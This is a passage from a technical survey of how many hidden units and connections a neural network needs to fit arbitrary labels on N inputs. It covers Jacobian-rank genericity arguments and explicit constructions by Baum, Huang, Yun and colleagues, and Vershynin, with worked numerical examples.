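
y = [F(θ) − F(θ₀)] / ε.

The combined network contains both copies, with no connections between one copy's hidden units and the other's. A single linear output unit multiplies the copies' outputs by 1/ε and −1/ε and adds the results. This network has twice as many hidden units as one copy and fits y exactly.

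Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy used this construction in 1996. Subtraction is necessary because rescaling the output of a single copy gives only multiples of the labelings near F(θ₀), which form a cone around one direction, (1, 1, 2, 0) in the example. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the doubled network slightly differently, starting it with two halves that are identical except for their opposite output weights, so that it outputs zero on every input. The labelings near zero include a small multiple of every labeling, and multiplying all output weights by the same number then gives the labeling itself.

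### From one set of inputs to almost every set

The argument so far applies to one set of inputs at a time. To extend it to generic inputs, we need analytic activations, which equal their Taylor series near every point. The exponential function and the usual smooth activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, are analytic, but the ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, so with these activations every entry of the Jacobian is an analytic function of the weights and inputs.

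The Jacobian has rank N if some N of its columns form a square matrix with a nonzero determinant. In *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023) sum the squares of the determinants for all choices of N columns. The sum is a single analytic function of the weights and inputs, and it is zero exactly where the rank is less than N.

If an analytic function on a connected region is nonzero somewhere, its zeros form a set of volume zero. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) and an appendix to *The probability of entanglement* (2007) give short proofs. With one variable, the power series around a zero t₀ starts with some term c(t − t₀)^r. This term is zero only at t₀ and outweighs the later terms nearby, so every zero is isolated.

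For several variables, the appendix reduces the problem to lines. Near any point, the function has a nonzero derivative of some order in some direction. Along each nearby line in that direction, it is an analytic function of one variable that is not identically zero, so its zeros on the line are isolated and have total length zero. Adding up these lengths over all the lines shows that the zeros have volume zero.

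Therefore, if the Jacobian has rank N for one choice of weights and inputs, it has rank N for almost every choice. For almost every set of inputs, the weights that fail to give rank N have volume zero. If this holds for one set of inputs, it still holds when those inputs move slightly.

In the example with cubes, replacing the input (0, 1) with (2, 0) creates an exception. The new input's row is (24, 0, 0, 0), which is eight times the row for (1, 0), and the rank drops to 3. The network's output on (2, 0) is always eight times its output on (1, 0), so no weights can fit labels that don't have this ratio. But two points drawn at random from the plane lie on the same line through the origin with probability zero.

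This proof does not work for ReLUs. A piecewise function can be zero on a whole region and nonzero elsewhere, as the ReLU is, so we can draw conclusions about nearby sets of inputs from one good set, but not about distant ones.

### The Jacobian of a two-layer network

Consider a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and one linear output, usually called a two-layer network. Let unit i have input weights w_i, bias b_i and output weight v_i, and let the activation be ψ. The derivative of the output on input x_k with respect to the weight from coordinate l to unit i is

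v_i · ψ′(w_i·x_k − b_i) · x_{k,l}.

Row k therefore consists of m copies of the input x_k, one per hidden unit, each multiplied by that unit's output weight and its slope on x_k. The Jacobian for the first-layer weights alone has N rows and md columns, so its rank is at most the smaller of N and md. The remaining question is whether the rank generically reaches this maximum.

One good example is enough, so we can choose inputs that make the calculation easy. Madden and Thrampoulidis use an example that they trace to Zhang and colleagues. They divide the N inputs into d groups of N/d, where the inputs in group l are zero except in coordinate l. The Jacobian row for an input in group l then has nonzero entries only in the m columns that belong to coordinate l, so the Jacobian splits into d separate blocks, each with N/d rows and m columns.

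Within a block, each input is a single number t_k and each hidden unit has a single relevant weight a_i. With zero biases, and apart from factors that do not affect the rank, the entries are ψ′(a_i t_k). Take the t_k to be different positive numbers, and suppose some combination of the rows were zero for every possible weight a, so that

c₁ψ′(at₁) + c₂ψ′(at₂) + … = 0.

If we expand ψ′ as a power series in a, the coefficient of a^r contains the factor c₁t₁^r + c₂t₂^r + …, which must be zero for every power r that appears in the series of ψ′. If ψ is not a polynomial, there are infinitely many such powers. For large r, the term with the largest t_k outweighs all the others, so its coefficient c_k must be zero. The same reasoning then applies to the next largest t_k, and so on until every c_k is zero. The rows are therefore independent as functions of a, and some choice of N/d weights gives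 the block full rank.

These inputs show that the sum of squared determinants is not zero everywhere, which is enough for the genericity argument even though the inputs are far from general position, with N/d of them on each coordinate axis. So for a non-polynomial analytic activation, the Jacobian has rank N for almost all weights and inputs once md ≥ N, meaning the first layer has at least as many connections as there are samples.

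### The theorem for smooth activations

Combining full rank with the second copy gives the main theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis. If m is even and md ≥ 2N, the network can fit any real labels on almost every set of N inputs. Its capacity is therefore at least about md/2. By the volume-zero argument, if m(d + 2) < N and the activation has a continuous derivative, then for any N inputs the network can fit almost none of the possible labelings. For 1,000 samples with 100 coordinates each, 20 hidden units are enough and nine are too few. The 20 units have 2,000 input connections, or two per sample.

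If the hidden units were fixed, the output weights could produce only a 20-dimensional subset of the 1,000-dimensional output space. Fitting all 1,000 labels therefore requires adjusting the input weights, though the adjustments can be very small.

The conditions on the activation are weaker than the proof so far suggests. It only has to be analytic around a single point, because small first-layer weights and suitable biases can keep all the weighted sums near that point. If the activation is a polynomial there, it must contain enough different terms. For a single power t^K and d inputs, the number of products of K inputs, (K + d − 1 choose K), must be at least the number of samples, N. With 10 inputs, this condition does not hold for squaring units when there are more than 55 samples. With 100 inputs, there are 171,700 products of three inputs, so the cubic activation is enough for 100,000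 samples.

The example with inputs on the coordinate axes could not have shown this, because for 100,000 inputs with 100 coordinates, it gives full rank only if ψ′ has at least 1,000 nonzero coefficients. Madden and Thrampoulidis therefore calculate the generic rank for polynomials directly, by expanding the determinants and showing that some terms never cancel.

A ReLU is a polynomial of degree at most one around any point other than zero, so the theorem does not cover it if there are more samples than input coordinates.

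Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy had stated a similar result for sigmoids and Gaussian functions, with about 2N/(d + 1) hidden units for a single output. They published only a sketch of the proof, and their condition depends on how quickly the activation's slope shrinks for inputs far from zero. For the earlier case of 1,000 samples with 90 inputs and 10 outputs, their theorem needs 200 hidden units, twice the minimum. Madden and Thrampoulidis need 240 because they use a separate group of hidden units for each output.

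This reasoning does not give the weights explicitly, but it leads to a test that can be run on real data without assuming the data are generic. One draws first-layer weights at random for m/2 hidden units, scales them down if the activation requires it, and computes the rank of the Jacobian. If the rank is N, a network with m hidden units can fit any labels on those inputs.

Inputs on a line fail the test because only two combinations of each hidden unit's weights and bias matter. With 20 hidden units and 100 coordinates, the 2,000 first-layer weights and 20 biases contribute at most 40 to the Jacobian's rank. The output weights add at most 20, so the network cannot fit most labelings of 1,000 such inputs.

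### ReLUs, deeper networks and transformers

For ReLUs, the slopes in the Jacobian are all 0 or 1, so they form a table that records which hidden units are active on which inputs. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) show in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* that for generic inputs, this table alone determines the rank of the first-layer Jacobian, as long as no output weight is zero. A large, square random table of zeros and ones is very unlikely to have dependent rows. They use this fact to prove that the Jacobian has rank N for all but a small share of the possible tables, provided that md ≥ N and the number of hidden units is at least of the order of log(N/d).

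But most of these tables may never occur. The pattern of one hidden unit without a bias is a labeling of the samples by a single threshold unit, so Cover's formula counts the possible patterns. With ten coordinates and 30 samples, one unit can produce 3.1% of all patterns, and three units together can produce only about 0.003% of all tables. A result that holds for most tables may therefore not hold for the few that can occur. If d is at least N and the inputs are in general position, every table occurs, so this problem does not arise. Karhadkar and colleagues also prove a version that measures regions of weights by volume, under extra assumptions on the data. In their experiments, networks go from mostly full rank to often rank deficient as they get smaller.

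The two-copy argument needs only one setting of the weights with full rank, even with ReLUs. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* uses weights chosen to suit the inputs rather than typical weights, and its construction needs four ReLUs for every d samples in general position.

In deeper networks, the last hidden layer plays the role of the first one above, with the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs. Suppose the last hidden layer has m units and the layer before it has k. Madden (2024) proves in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* that the last hidden layer's Jacobian generically has rank N once m(k − 1) ≥ N. The activations must be analytic at some point and not polynomial there. Doubling the number of units in the last hidden layer then allows the network to fit all labelings, again with about two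 connections per sample.

Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, apply a related rank argument to a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models. Each sample is a context, which is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and its label is a list of probabilities for the next token. They prove that self-attention, the part of a transformer that combines the tokens of a context, can map each distinct context to a different nonzero number. The rest of the network then only has to fit a label to each number. A weighted average of the tokens also works, so the proof does not depend on anything specific to self-attention.

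If the vocabulary has ω tokens, each label contains ω − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A model with p parameters can therefore fit arbitrary probabilities for at most p/(ω − 1) contexts, or about 20,000 contexts with a billion parameters and 50,000 tokens. Madden and colleagues show that the one-layer transformer reaches a constant fraction of this limit. In their experiments, transformers of about the minimum size reached the lowest possible error after training.

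## Explicit small networks that fit any labels

For networks with one hidden layer, a few short proofs show how to compute all the weights from the inputs and labels, whereas the rank of the Jacobian only guarantees that suitable weights exist. The simplest procedures use one hidden unit per sample. Baum's method fits d samples at a time and needs far fewer units.

### One ReLU per sample

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* describes a ReLU network with 2N + d adjustable numbers that fits any real labels on any N distinct d-dimensional inputs. Building it takes three steps.

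1. Pick a direction a and compute the projection a·x of every input. A random direction gives N different projections with probability one, because two inputs share a projection only if a is perpendicular to their difference.
2. Sort the projections and place one bias just below each of them, but above the previous projection. Hidden unit j computes ReLU(a·x − b_j), so it outputs 0 on the first j − 1 inputs and a positive number on all the others.
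3. Work out the output weights one by one, starting from the smallest projection.

Suppose three inputs have projections 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, −1 and 1, and the biases are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The hidden units then produce these outputs:

| Projection | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only unit 1 is active on the first input, so 0.5w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 2. On the second input, 1.5×2 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. On the third, 2.5×2 + 1.5×(−8) + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16. Each further input adds one equation and one new unknown with a nonzero coefficient, so the procedure works for any labels.

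Between the inputs, this network's output varies more widely than the labels do, rising to 2 at projection 1.5 and falling to −4 at 2.5. The procedure also allows biases of 0, 1 and 2. The same steps then give the output weights 1, −3 and 4, and the network joins the three labels with straight lines.

All N units share the direction a, so it appears only once in the total of 2N + d. For 10,000 inputs with 100 coordinates, the total is 20,100. An ordinary fully connected hidden layer would store 10,000 copies of a, which is a million weights. A single linear unit in front of the hidden layer avoids the copies by computing the projection once. It has 100 incoming and 10,000 outgoing connections, and another 10,000 lead from the hidden layer to the output, so the network has about two connections per sample. This network can fit any distinct inputs, even if they all lie on one line, so reaching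 about two connections per sample doesn't require general position.

The number of units is harder to reduce. For inputs with a single coordinate, *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves that one hidden layer of W ReLUs with an output bias can fit any labels on W + 1 inputs, but in general not on W + 2. The projection turns every input into a single number, so this method always needs about N units. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* sketches a way to make the network narrower by making it deeper. The construction splits the line into k intervals, fits the inputs in each with a separate layer of about N/k units, and adds a few units that select the layer for a given input.

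### One unit of almost any kind per sample

The triangular system above relies on the shape of the ReLU. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* proves with elementary linear algebra that N hidden units are enough for any ordinary activation that is not a polynomial.

On N fixed inputs, a hidden unit produces a column of N outputs. The construction adds hidden units one at a time, keeping each new unit only if its column is not a weighted sum of the earlier columns. Once there are N independent columns, any list of N labels can be written as a weighted sum of them, and solving N linear equations gives the output weights.

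This procedure could get stuck only if the columns of all possible units lay in a space with fewer than N dimensions. The outputs of every network with one hidden layer, however wide, would then lie in that space too. But by the universal approximation theorem, wide enough networks with a non-polynomial activation come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, and some continuous function passes through any N labels. So another useful unit always exists. The procedure can get stuck with polynomial activations, as it did with the squaring units at 55 samples.

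The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes an output bias in the same argument. The bias acts as a column of ones, so N − 1 hidden units are enough.

For threshold units, Huang and Huang (1991), in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons*, gave an explicit recipe that also uses N − 1 units. It starts with the input farthest from the origin. This input lies on the surface of a ball that contains all the others, so a hyperplane can separate it from them. The first hidden unit outputs 1 on that input's side of the hyperplane and 0 on the other side. The recipe then sets the input aside and repeats the step with the remaining inputs until only one is left. Each unit therefore outputs 1 on its own input and 0 on all later inputs. The output weights are found by working backwards. The last input activates no hidden unit, so its label fixes the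 output bias, and each earlier label then fixes one output weight. No recipe can use fewer units, because a threshold network needs at least N − 1 units in its last hidden layer to fit arbitrary real labels.

In all these networks, the hidden units depend only on the inputs, so fitting new labels requires changing only the N output weights, or N − 1 weights and a bias. But if each hidden unit has its own weights, a network for 10,000 inputs with 100 coordinates each has about a million parameters, or 100 per sample, and the labels determine only 1% of them.

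### Baum's construction for yes/no labels

Baum reduced the number of units by making better use of each unit's weights. A hyperplane in d dimensions, the set of points where u·x = b, can pass through any d points, just as a line in the plane can pass through any two.

Suppose at most half of the inputs are labeled yes. Choose d of these inputs and find a hyperplane u·x = b that passes through them. Then create two threshold units with the same weights u and with biases b − τ and b + τ, for some small τ. Their outputs differ only on inputs in the thin slab between u·x = b − τ and u·x = b + τ, so giving them output weights 1 and −1 yields 1 inside the slab and 0 outside it. Repeat this with the next d inputs labeled yes until none are left. The sum over all slabs is 1 on every input labeled yes and 0 on all the others.

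For example, let the inputs labeled yes be (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the inputs labeled no be (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 2). No single threshold unit can separate the yes inputs from the no inputs, because the segment between the two yes inputs crosses the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 passes through both yes inputs, and x₁ + 2x₂ equals 0, 3 and 7 on the no inputs. The nearest of these values to 2 is 3, so τ = 0.5 is small enough. Two threshold units with weights (1, 2) and biases 1.5 and 2.5 then fit all five labels.

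If yes is the rarer label, at most N/2 inputs have it, and they form at most ⌈N/(2d)⌉ batches, where the brackets mean rounding up. With two units per batch, the network has about N/d hidden units. If no is the rarer label, one builds slabs around the no inputs and subtracts the result from 1.

The construction uses general position to ensure that the hyperplane through a batch misses all other inputs. Suppose the example also had an input at (4, −1) with the label no. This input lies on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, so it would be inside the slab however small τ was. General position rules this out because no hyperplane can contain more than d inputs, and this one already contains d. If the last batch has fewer than d inputs, one can tilt its hyperplane until it misses all inputs outside the batch.

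Rajput and colleagues also mention the condition used in Cover's theorem, that any d inputs are linearly independent. This condition is not enough for Baum's construction. For example, any two of the inputs (0, 1), (2, 0) and (4, −1) are linearly independent, but all three lie on one line.

When the inputs are not in general position, the batches have to be smaller. If all inputs lie on one line, a hyperplane through two of them contains the whole line, so each slab can hold only one input. Rajput and colleagues note that extending Baum's construction directly to inputs on a very low-dimensional plane takes on the order of N units and Nd weights. If 10,000 inputs with 100 coordinates lie in a 10-dimensional subspace and are in general position within it, each slab can hold ten inputs, and the network needs about 1,000 units instead of 100.

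Huang and Huang simplify the output weights further by reversing one unit of each pair, so that both units are active inside the slab and exactly one is active outside it. With 50 pairs, each yes input activates 51 units and each no input activates 50. Every output weight can then be 1, and the output is yes if the sum exceeds 50.5.

Baum also showed that for some labelings no network with one hidden layer of threshold units can be smaller. A simple example shows this, up to rounding, with inputs on the curve (t, t², …, t^d) and labels that alternate along it. A threshold unit switches on this curve only where a polynomial of degree d in t crosses zero, so it switches at most d times. Alternating labels require N − 1 switches, so the first layer needs at least (N − 1)/d units. These inputs are in general position, so the difficulty of fitting them does not come from a special arrangement.

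### The same batches with ReLUs and real-valued labels

A slab made of threshold units can add the same number to all d of its inputs, but it can't give them d different labels. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* solves this by replacing each threshold unit with a pair of ReLUs. For a small number δ and a second list of weights v, the pair computes

[ReLU((u + δv)·x − b) − ReLU(u·x − b)] / δ.

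If u·x is clearly below b, both ReLUs output zero. If it is clearly above b, both are active, everything except δv·x cancels, and the result is v·x. The pair is therefore a gated linear function that outputs v·x on one side of the hyperplane u·x = b and 0 on the other. For a finite set of inputs, none on the hyperplane, this is exact once δ is small enough that adding δv·x never changes which ReLUs are active.

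To fit a batch of d inputs, we again find a hyperplane u·x = b through them and choose a small τ. A pair with its gate at b − τ, minus a pair with its gate at b + τ, outputs v·x inside the slab and 0 outside it. We can still choose the d entries of v, so we fit the labels by solving the d linear equations v·x_k = y_k, one for each input.

In the example, let the labels of (0, 1) and (2, 0) now be 3 and −2. The equations are v₂ = 3 and 2v₁ = −2, so v = (−1, 3). With u = (1, 2), gates at 1.5 and 2.5, and δ = 0.1, the four ReLUs have only two different sets of input weights, (1, 2) and (0.9, 2.3). They give:

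| Input | u·x | Pair with gate at 1.5 | Pair with gate at 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For example, on the input (0, 1), the first pair computes (0.8 − 0.5)/0.1 = 3. Later batches give the other three inputs their labels and output 0 on these two inputs. Because the batches don't interfere, one can solve them in any order. N inputs form ⌈N/d⌉ batches of four ReLUs each, so the network has 4⌈N/d⌉ hidden units.

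*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* assumes in its proof that general position makes the d equations solvable. This can fail if the hyperplane through a batch contains the origin. For example, in a batch of (1, 1) and (2, 2), v·x is always twice as large on the second input, so no v gives both inputs the label 1. Lowering the bias of the first ReLU in each pair by δc fixes this, because it changes the gated function from v·x to v·x + c and so adds an unknown. The equations then always have a solution for d inputs in general position, with N larger than d.

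### Comparing the sizes

For N = 10,000 inputs with d = 100 coordinates, the constructions have these sizes:

| Construction | Labels | Condition on inputs | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared projection, ReLU | Real | Distinct | 10,000 | 20,100, counting the direction once |
| One independent unit per sample | Real | Distinct | 10,000 | About 1,020,000 |
| Baum's slabs, threshold | Yes/no | General position | About 100 | About 10,200 |
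| Batches of four ReLUs | Real | General position | 400 | About 41,000 |

Each of the 400 ReLUs in the last row has 100 input weights, a bias and an output weight, for a total of 40,800 parameters, or about four per sample. Many of these are copies or near copies, since the four ReLUs of a batch share the same u. The labels affect the network mainly through v, which has 100 entries per batch, or 10,000 in total. That is one per sample, consistent with the counting rule.

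The volume-zero argument shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least 99 hidden units for these inputs, so the batch construction uses at most about four times the minimum. For smooth activations, the Jacobian argument shows that 200 units are enough.

Batching uses fewer ReLUs than assigning one to each sample only when inputs have more than four coordinates. The five inputs in the plane would take three batches and twelve ReLUs, instead of the five needed with one per sample.

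### Whether training finds such weights

These constructions choose each weight for a specific purpose, using the whole data set. They also need very thin slabs. If 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, the hyperplane through a batch typically passes within about a hundred-thousandth of another input. The slab has to be thinner than that, which makes some weights very large. The proofs give no reason to think that gradient descent from random weights would produce such slabs.

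*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* also gives a construction closer to training. It uses the same pairs of ReLUs but draws u at random, so each pair is active on roughly half of the inputs. The vector v is the sum of the active inputs, each multiplied by its remaining error. Up to scale, this is the first step that gradient descent on the squared error would take from v = 0. The construction then adds a small multiple of the pair to the network, recomputes the errors, and repeats with a new random u. If the inputs point in sufficiently different directions, the expected squared error falls to a fraction ε of its initial value with on the order of (N/d)·log(1/ε) units, times a factor that depends on how well spread the inputs are. The fit is approximate, but no step requires a hyperplane through chosen inputs. The paper also credits Amit Daniely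 with a proof that gradient descent itself succeeds with close to N/d units if both inputs and labels are random.

A network too small to fit every labeling may still fit the one at hand, but it can be hard to determine whether suitable weights exist. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) proved that this problem is NP-complete for certain activations, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of famously hard problems. The constructions avoid this difficulty because their networks are large enough to fit every labeling. For the 10,000 inputs above, the batch method finds 100 hyperplanes and solves 100 systems of 100 equations, which takes a computer seconds.

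## Deep networks: why connections count and units do not

In a fully connected network, the number of connections between two neighbouring layers is the product of their sizes. Two hidden layers of 1,000 units each have a million connections between them, so if a network can fit about one sample per connection, 2,000 hidden units should be enough for a million samples. With inputs of 100 coordinates, Baum's construction with one hidden layer needs about 10,000 units to fit as many. In 1988 Baum therefore asked whether a deep network with about √N hidden units in total could fit N samples.

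Depth can save units in this way only if N is large compared with d², because otherwise N/d is already smaller than √N. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per photograph. Yun and colleagues calculate that 106 ReLUs in one hidden layer can fit any labels on these photographs if the photographs are in general position. Their construction for deeper networks would need more than 900.

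A network of any depth cannot fit N arbitrary real-valued labels with far fewer than √N units. Every connection between hidden units joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, so h hidden units have at most h²/4 connections between them. With 100 inputs, a network needs about 1,900 hidden units to have a million parameters. Madden proves that about 2√(2N) units, or 2,830 for a million samples, are enough for generic data if the activation is analytic at some point and not a polynomial there.

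### Two hidden layers of continuous units

The first answers to Baum's question concerned sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In 1993 Masami Yamasaki claimed that a deep sigmoid network can fit N samples with inputs in general position if N is at most about half the number of connections from the inputs plus a quarter of those between hidden layers. For a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the limit is 299,500 samples. Yamasaki published no full proof, and Yun and colleagues could not find one elsewhere.

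Guang-Bin Huang proved a version for two hidden layers in 2003, for any distinct inputs. The proof divides the N samples into K groups and assigns each group one unit in the second hidden layer. The first hidden layer has N/K units with random input weights. With probability one, their outputs on the N/K inputs of any one group are linearly independent, so a second-layer unit can produce any list of weighted sums on its own group. Another 2K first-layer units act as filters, so that each second-layer unit responds only to its own group. The network has N/K + 3K hidden units in total. Choosing K to minimize this gives 2√(3N), or about 3,460 for a million samples. The network reproduces the labels to any desired accuracy rather than exactly.

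Huang's argument does not carry over to ReLUs, because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so random units may not give independent outputs. Yun and colleagues instead choose every weight explicitly. They use hard-tanh units, which output the weighted sum if it lies between −1 and 1, −1 if it is lower, and 1 if it is higher. The inputs only have to be distinct, and the construction again starts by projecting them onto a line and sorting them.

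Suppose four inputs have projections t = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with labels 0.5, −0.5, 0 and −1. The first hidden layer has two units, which clip t − 1.5 and 3.5 − t to give outputs a and b. The second hidden layer also has two units, which clip 3a + 4b − 2 and 5 − 3a − 4b.

| t | a | b | Second layer, unit 1 | Second layer, unit 2 | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
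| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first layer divides the inputs into two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and each of its units distinguishes the members of one group. Unit 1 in the second layer fits one input from each group, t = 1 and t = 4. This gives two equations for three unknowns, the two weights and the bias, so the weights can be made larger without changing the sums on these two inputs. Large enough weights raise the sums on the other two inputs above 1, so the unit outputs exactly 1 there. Unit 2 fits the inputs t = 2 and t = 3 in the same way. Every input then gets its label from one unit and a 1 from the other.

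With p units in the first hidden layer and q in the second, the same method fits pq inputs. The first layer forms p groups of q inputs, and each second-layer unit fits one input from every group, which is one per incoming connection. Some of the clipped outputs are now −1, but Yun and colleagues alternate the order of the inputs from group to group so that the clipped outputs always sum to 1.

Two ReLUs can reproduce a hard-tanh unit, so a ReLU network needs twice as many units in each layer. Fitting a million samples then takes two hidden layers of 2,000 ReLUs each. With 100 input coordinates, this network has about 4.2 million parameters, whereas one hidden layer with a separately weighted ReLU for each sample has about 102 million. For a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Yun and colleagues assign each class its own number and fit these numbers with two hidden layers, as before. A third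 hidden layer of 4,000 ReLUs then converts the number into one output per class.

They also show that connections from the inputs do not help in the worst case. Along a straight line through the input space, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, and fitting labels that alternate between −1 and 1 at N evenly spaced points on the line takes at least N − 1 pieces. A network with hidden layers of m₁ and m₂ ReLUs cannot fit these labels if N is greater than 2m₁m₂ + m₂ + 2. For example, a network with 10,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has more than a million connections, but it can fit at most 20,102 such samples, about twice the number of connections between its hidden layers.

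In deeper networks, separate pairs of neighbouring layers can each fit a share of the samples, while a few extra units carry the projected input and the results so far to later layers. The network can then fit a number of samples proportional to the total number of connections within these pairs. This is the best possible up to a constant factor because, by the volume-zero argument, no ReLU network of any depth can fit more arbitrary real labels than it has parameters.

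### Why threshold units are harder

In the example with four inputs, the second layer relies on the exact sizes of a and b. A threshold unit would reduce a group of inputs to at most two values, and later layers could not recover the lost differences. Threshold networks also need at least N − 1 units in the last hidden layer to fit arbitrary real labels, so Baum's question about them makes sense only for yes/no labels.

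Even for yes/no labels, √N units are not always enough to fit N inputs if the inputs only have to be in general position. If the inputs lie on the curve (t, t², …, t^d) and their labels alternate along it, the first layer needs at least (N − 1)/d units, however many layers follow. The same bound holds for a network with one hidden layer. For a million inputs with 100 coordinates each, the first layer needs at least 10,000 units, while √N is 1,000.

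If all inputs lie on a straight line, a first layer of 1,000 threshold units can tell apart at most 1,001 of them. Requiring inputs in a ball of radius 1 to be at least δ apart rules out such cases when N is large, because a line through the ball has room for at most 1 + 2/δ inputs. Rajput and colleagues note that Baum's inputs on the curve are also very close together, with a smallest distance of order 1/N or less after scaling to radius 1.

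### Vershynin's construction

Vershynin answered Baum's question for separated inputs in 2020, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses two random layers to make the inputs nearly perpendicular, so that a single threshold unit can treat many of them almost independently.

Each unit in the first random layer draws its weights from a normal distribution and has a high bias, so it is active on only a few inputs. For an input of length 1, the weighted sum has a standard normal distribution, so a unit with a bias of 2.33 has a 1% chance of being active. A layer of 10,000 such units turns each input into a list of zeros and ones with about 100 ones. If two inputs are perpendicular, their weighted sums are independent, so only about one unit is active on both.

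If two inputs are at an angle of 60 degrees, the cosine of the angle is 0.5 (it is 1 for inputs in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones), and their weighted sums are correlated. But a sum above 2.33 is rare, and a unit that exceeds this level on one input has only about a 13% chance of exceeding it on the other. The two lists therefore share about 13 of their 100 ones, and the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.13. A second random layer of the same kind reduces this cosine to about 0.02.

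Vershynin's proof bounds each layer separately. If two inputs of length 1 are a distance δ apart and the bias is b, the expected overlap of their lists is at most 2·exp(−b²δ²/8) times the expected number of ones in one list. A high bias makes the lists nearly perpendicular even when the inputs are moderately close. Once the cosine of the angle between the lists is small compared with 1/b², the second layer brings the overlap close to that of independent random lists. If the second layer has m units and each is active with probability 1/√m, the cosine falls to about 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

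The next step uses these nearly perpendicular lists to fit the labels. Let v_k be the list for input k, scaled to length 1. Each input labeled yes gets a random sign, and the weight vector w is the sum of the vectors v_k for these inputs, each multiplied by its sign. The product w·v_k is then the sum of two parts. The first is 1 or −1 if input k is labeled yes, and 0 if it is labeled no. The second is noise from the overlaps between v_k and the vectors of yes inputs other than k.

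With 100 yes inputs and cosines of 0.02, the noise would reach about 2 if all signs were equal. With random signs, most of it cancels, and its typical size is 0.2. The size of w·v_k is then near 1 for yes inputs and near 0 for no inputs. Two threshold units can detect the difference, one active when w·v_k is above ½ and the other when it is below −½. With a smaller batch, some choice of signs keeps the noise below ½ on all inputs at once.

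The typical squared noise is at most about the number of yes inputs divided by m, so one pair of threshold units can fit about m samples, again up to logarithmic factors. This sample count is proportional to the number of units in the layer below, not yet to the number of connections.

To fit more samples, we can split the yes inputs into batches of about m. The r units in the next layer form r/2 pairs, and each pair handles one batch, treating all other inputs as if they had the label no. The output is yes if any of the r units is active. The network then fits on the order of m·r samples, one per connection between the two layers.

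Each additional layer can fit a new batch of samples. Some of its units copy the output of the first random layer forward, others apply the second random step to that output, and the rest fit the new batch. The number of samples the network can fit therefore grows with the total number of connections between the later layers.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem covers networks of threshold units, ReLUs or a mixture of the two, with a threshold unit as output. Let W be the number of connections between hidden layers from the second hidden layer onwards. For suitable constants C and c, the network can fit any yes/no labels on N inputs if all of these conditions hold:

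- Every input has length 1.
- Any two inputs are at least C·√(log log n_max / log n_min) apart, where n_max and n_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest hidden layers.
- W is at least C·N·log⁵N.
- N and n_max are both at most exp(c·n_min^(1/5)), which rules out exponentially narrow layers.

W is large enough if two hidden layers of about √N units, up to powers of log N, follow the first hidden layer. This confirms Baum's guess up to logarithmic factors. For sufficiently separated inputs, the number of connections is also within logarithmic factors of the minimum, since threshold networks need at least N/log₂N parameters.

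The logarithmic factors are large at practical sizes. For a million samples, log⁵N is about 500,000, so the theorem requires that many connections per sample, times a constant. The required distance between inputs shrinks very slowly as the layers grow. Ignoring the constant, it is 0.49 for layers of 10,000 units and 0.40 for layers of 100 million. Vershynin suspects that the form of this condition and the requirement that inputs have unit length may come from the method of proof. If the inputs are already nearly perpendicular, the random layers are unnecessary, and all connections count towards W.

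According to Vershynin, a network with three hidden layers can fit roughly as many samples as a deeper one with the same number of connections, so adding more layers does not reduce the number of connections needed. ReLU networks with very precise weights are an exception, since they can fit separated data with only about √N parameters, close to the range that Yang and Yang study. Vershynin also notes that ordinary training does not seem to produce anything like this arrangement of batches across layers.

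### Allowing inputs to be closer together

For a fixed minimum distance δ, the first layers in Vershynin's construction must have at least on the order of exp(1/δ²) units, which is a 44-digit number when δ = 0.1. Rajput and colleagues replaced this exponential with a term close to 1/δ. Their threshold network has on the order of 1/δ + √N units and d/δ + N weights, up to logarithmic factors. The inputs must lie within a ball of radius 1 but no longer need to have length 1.

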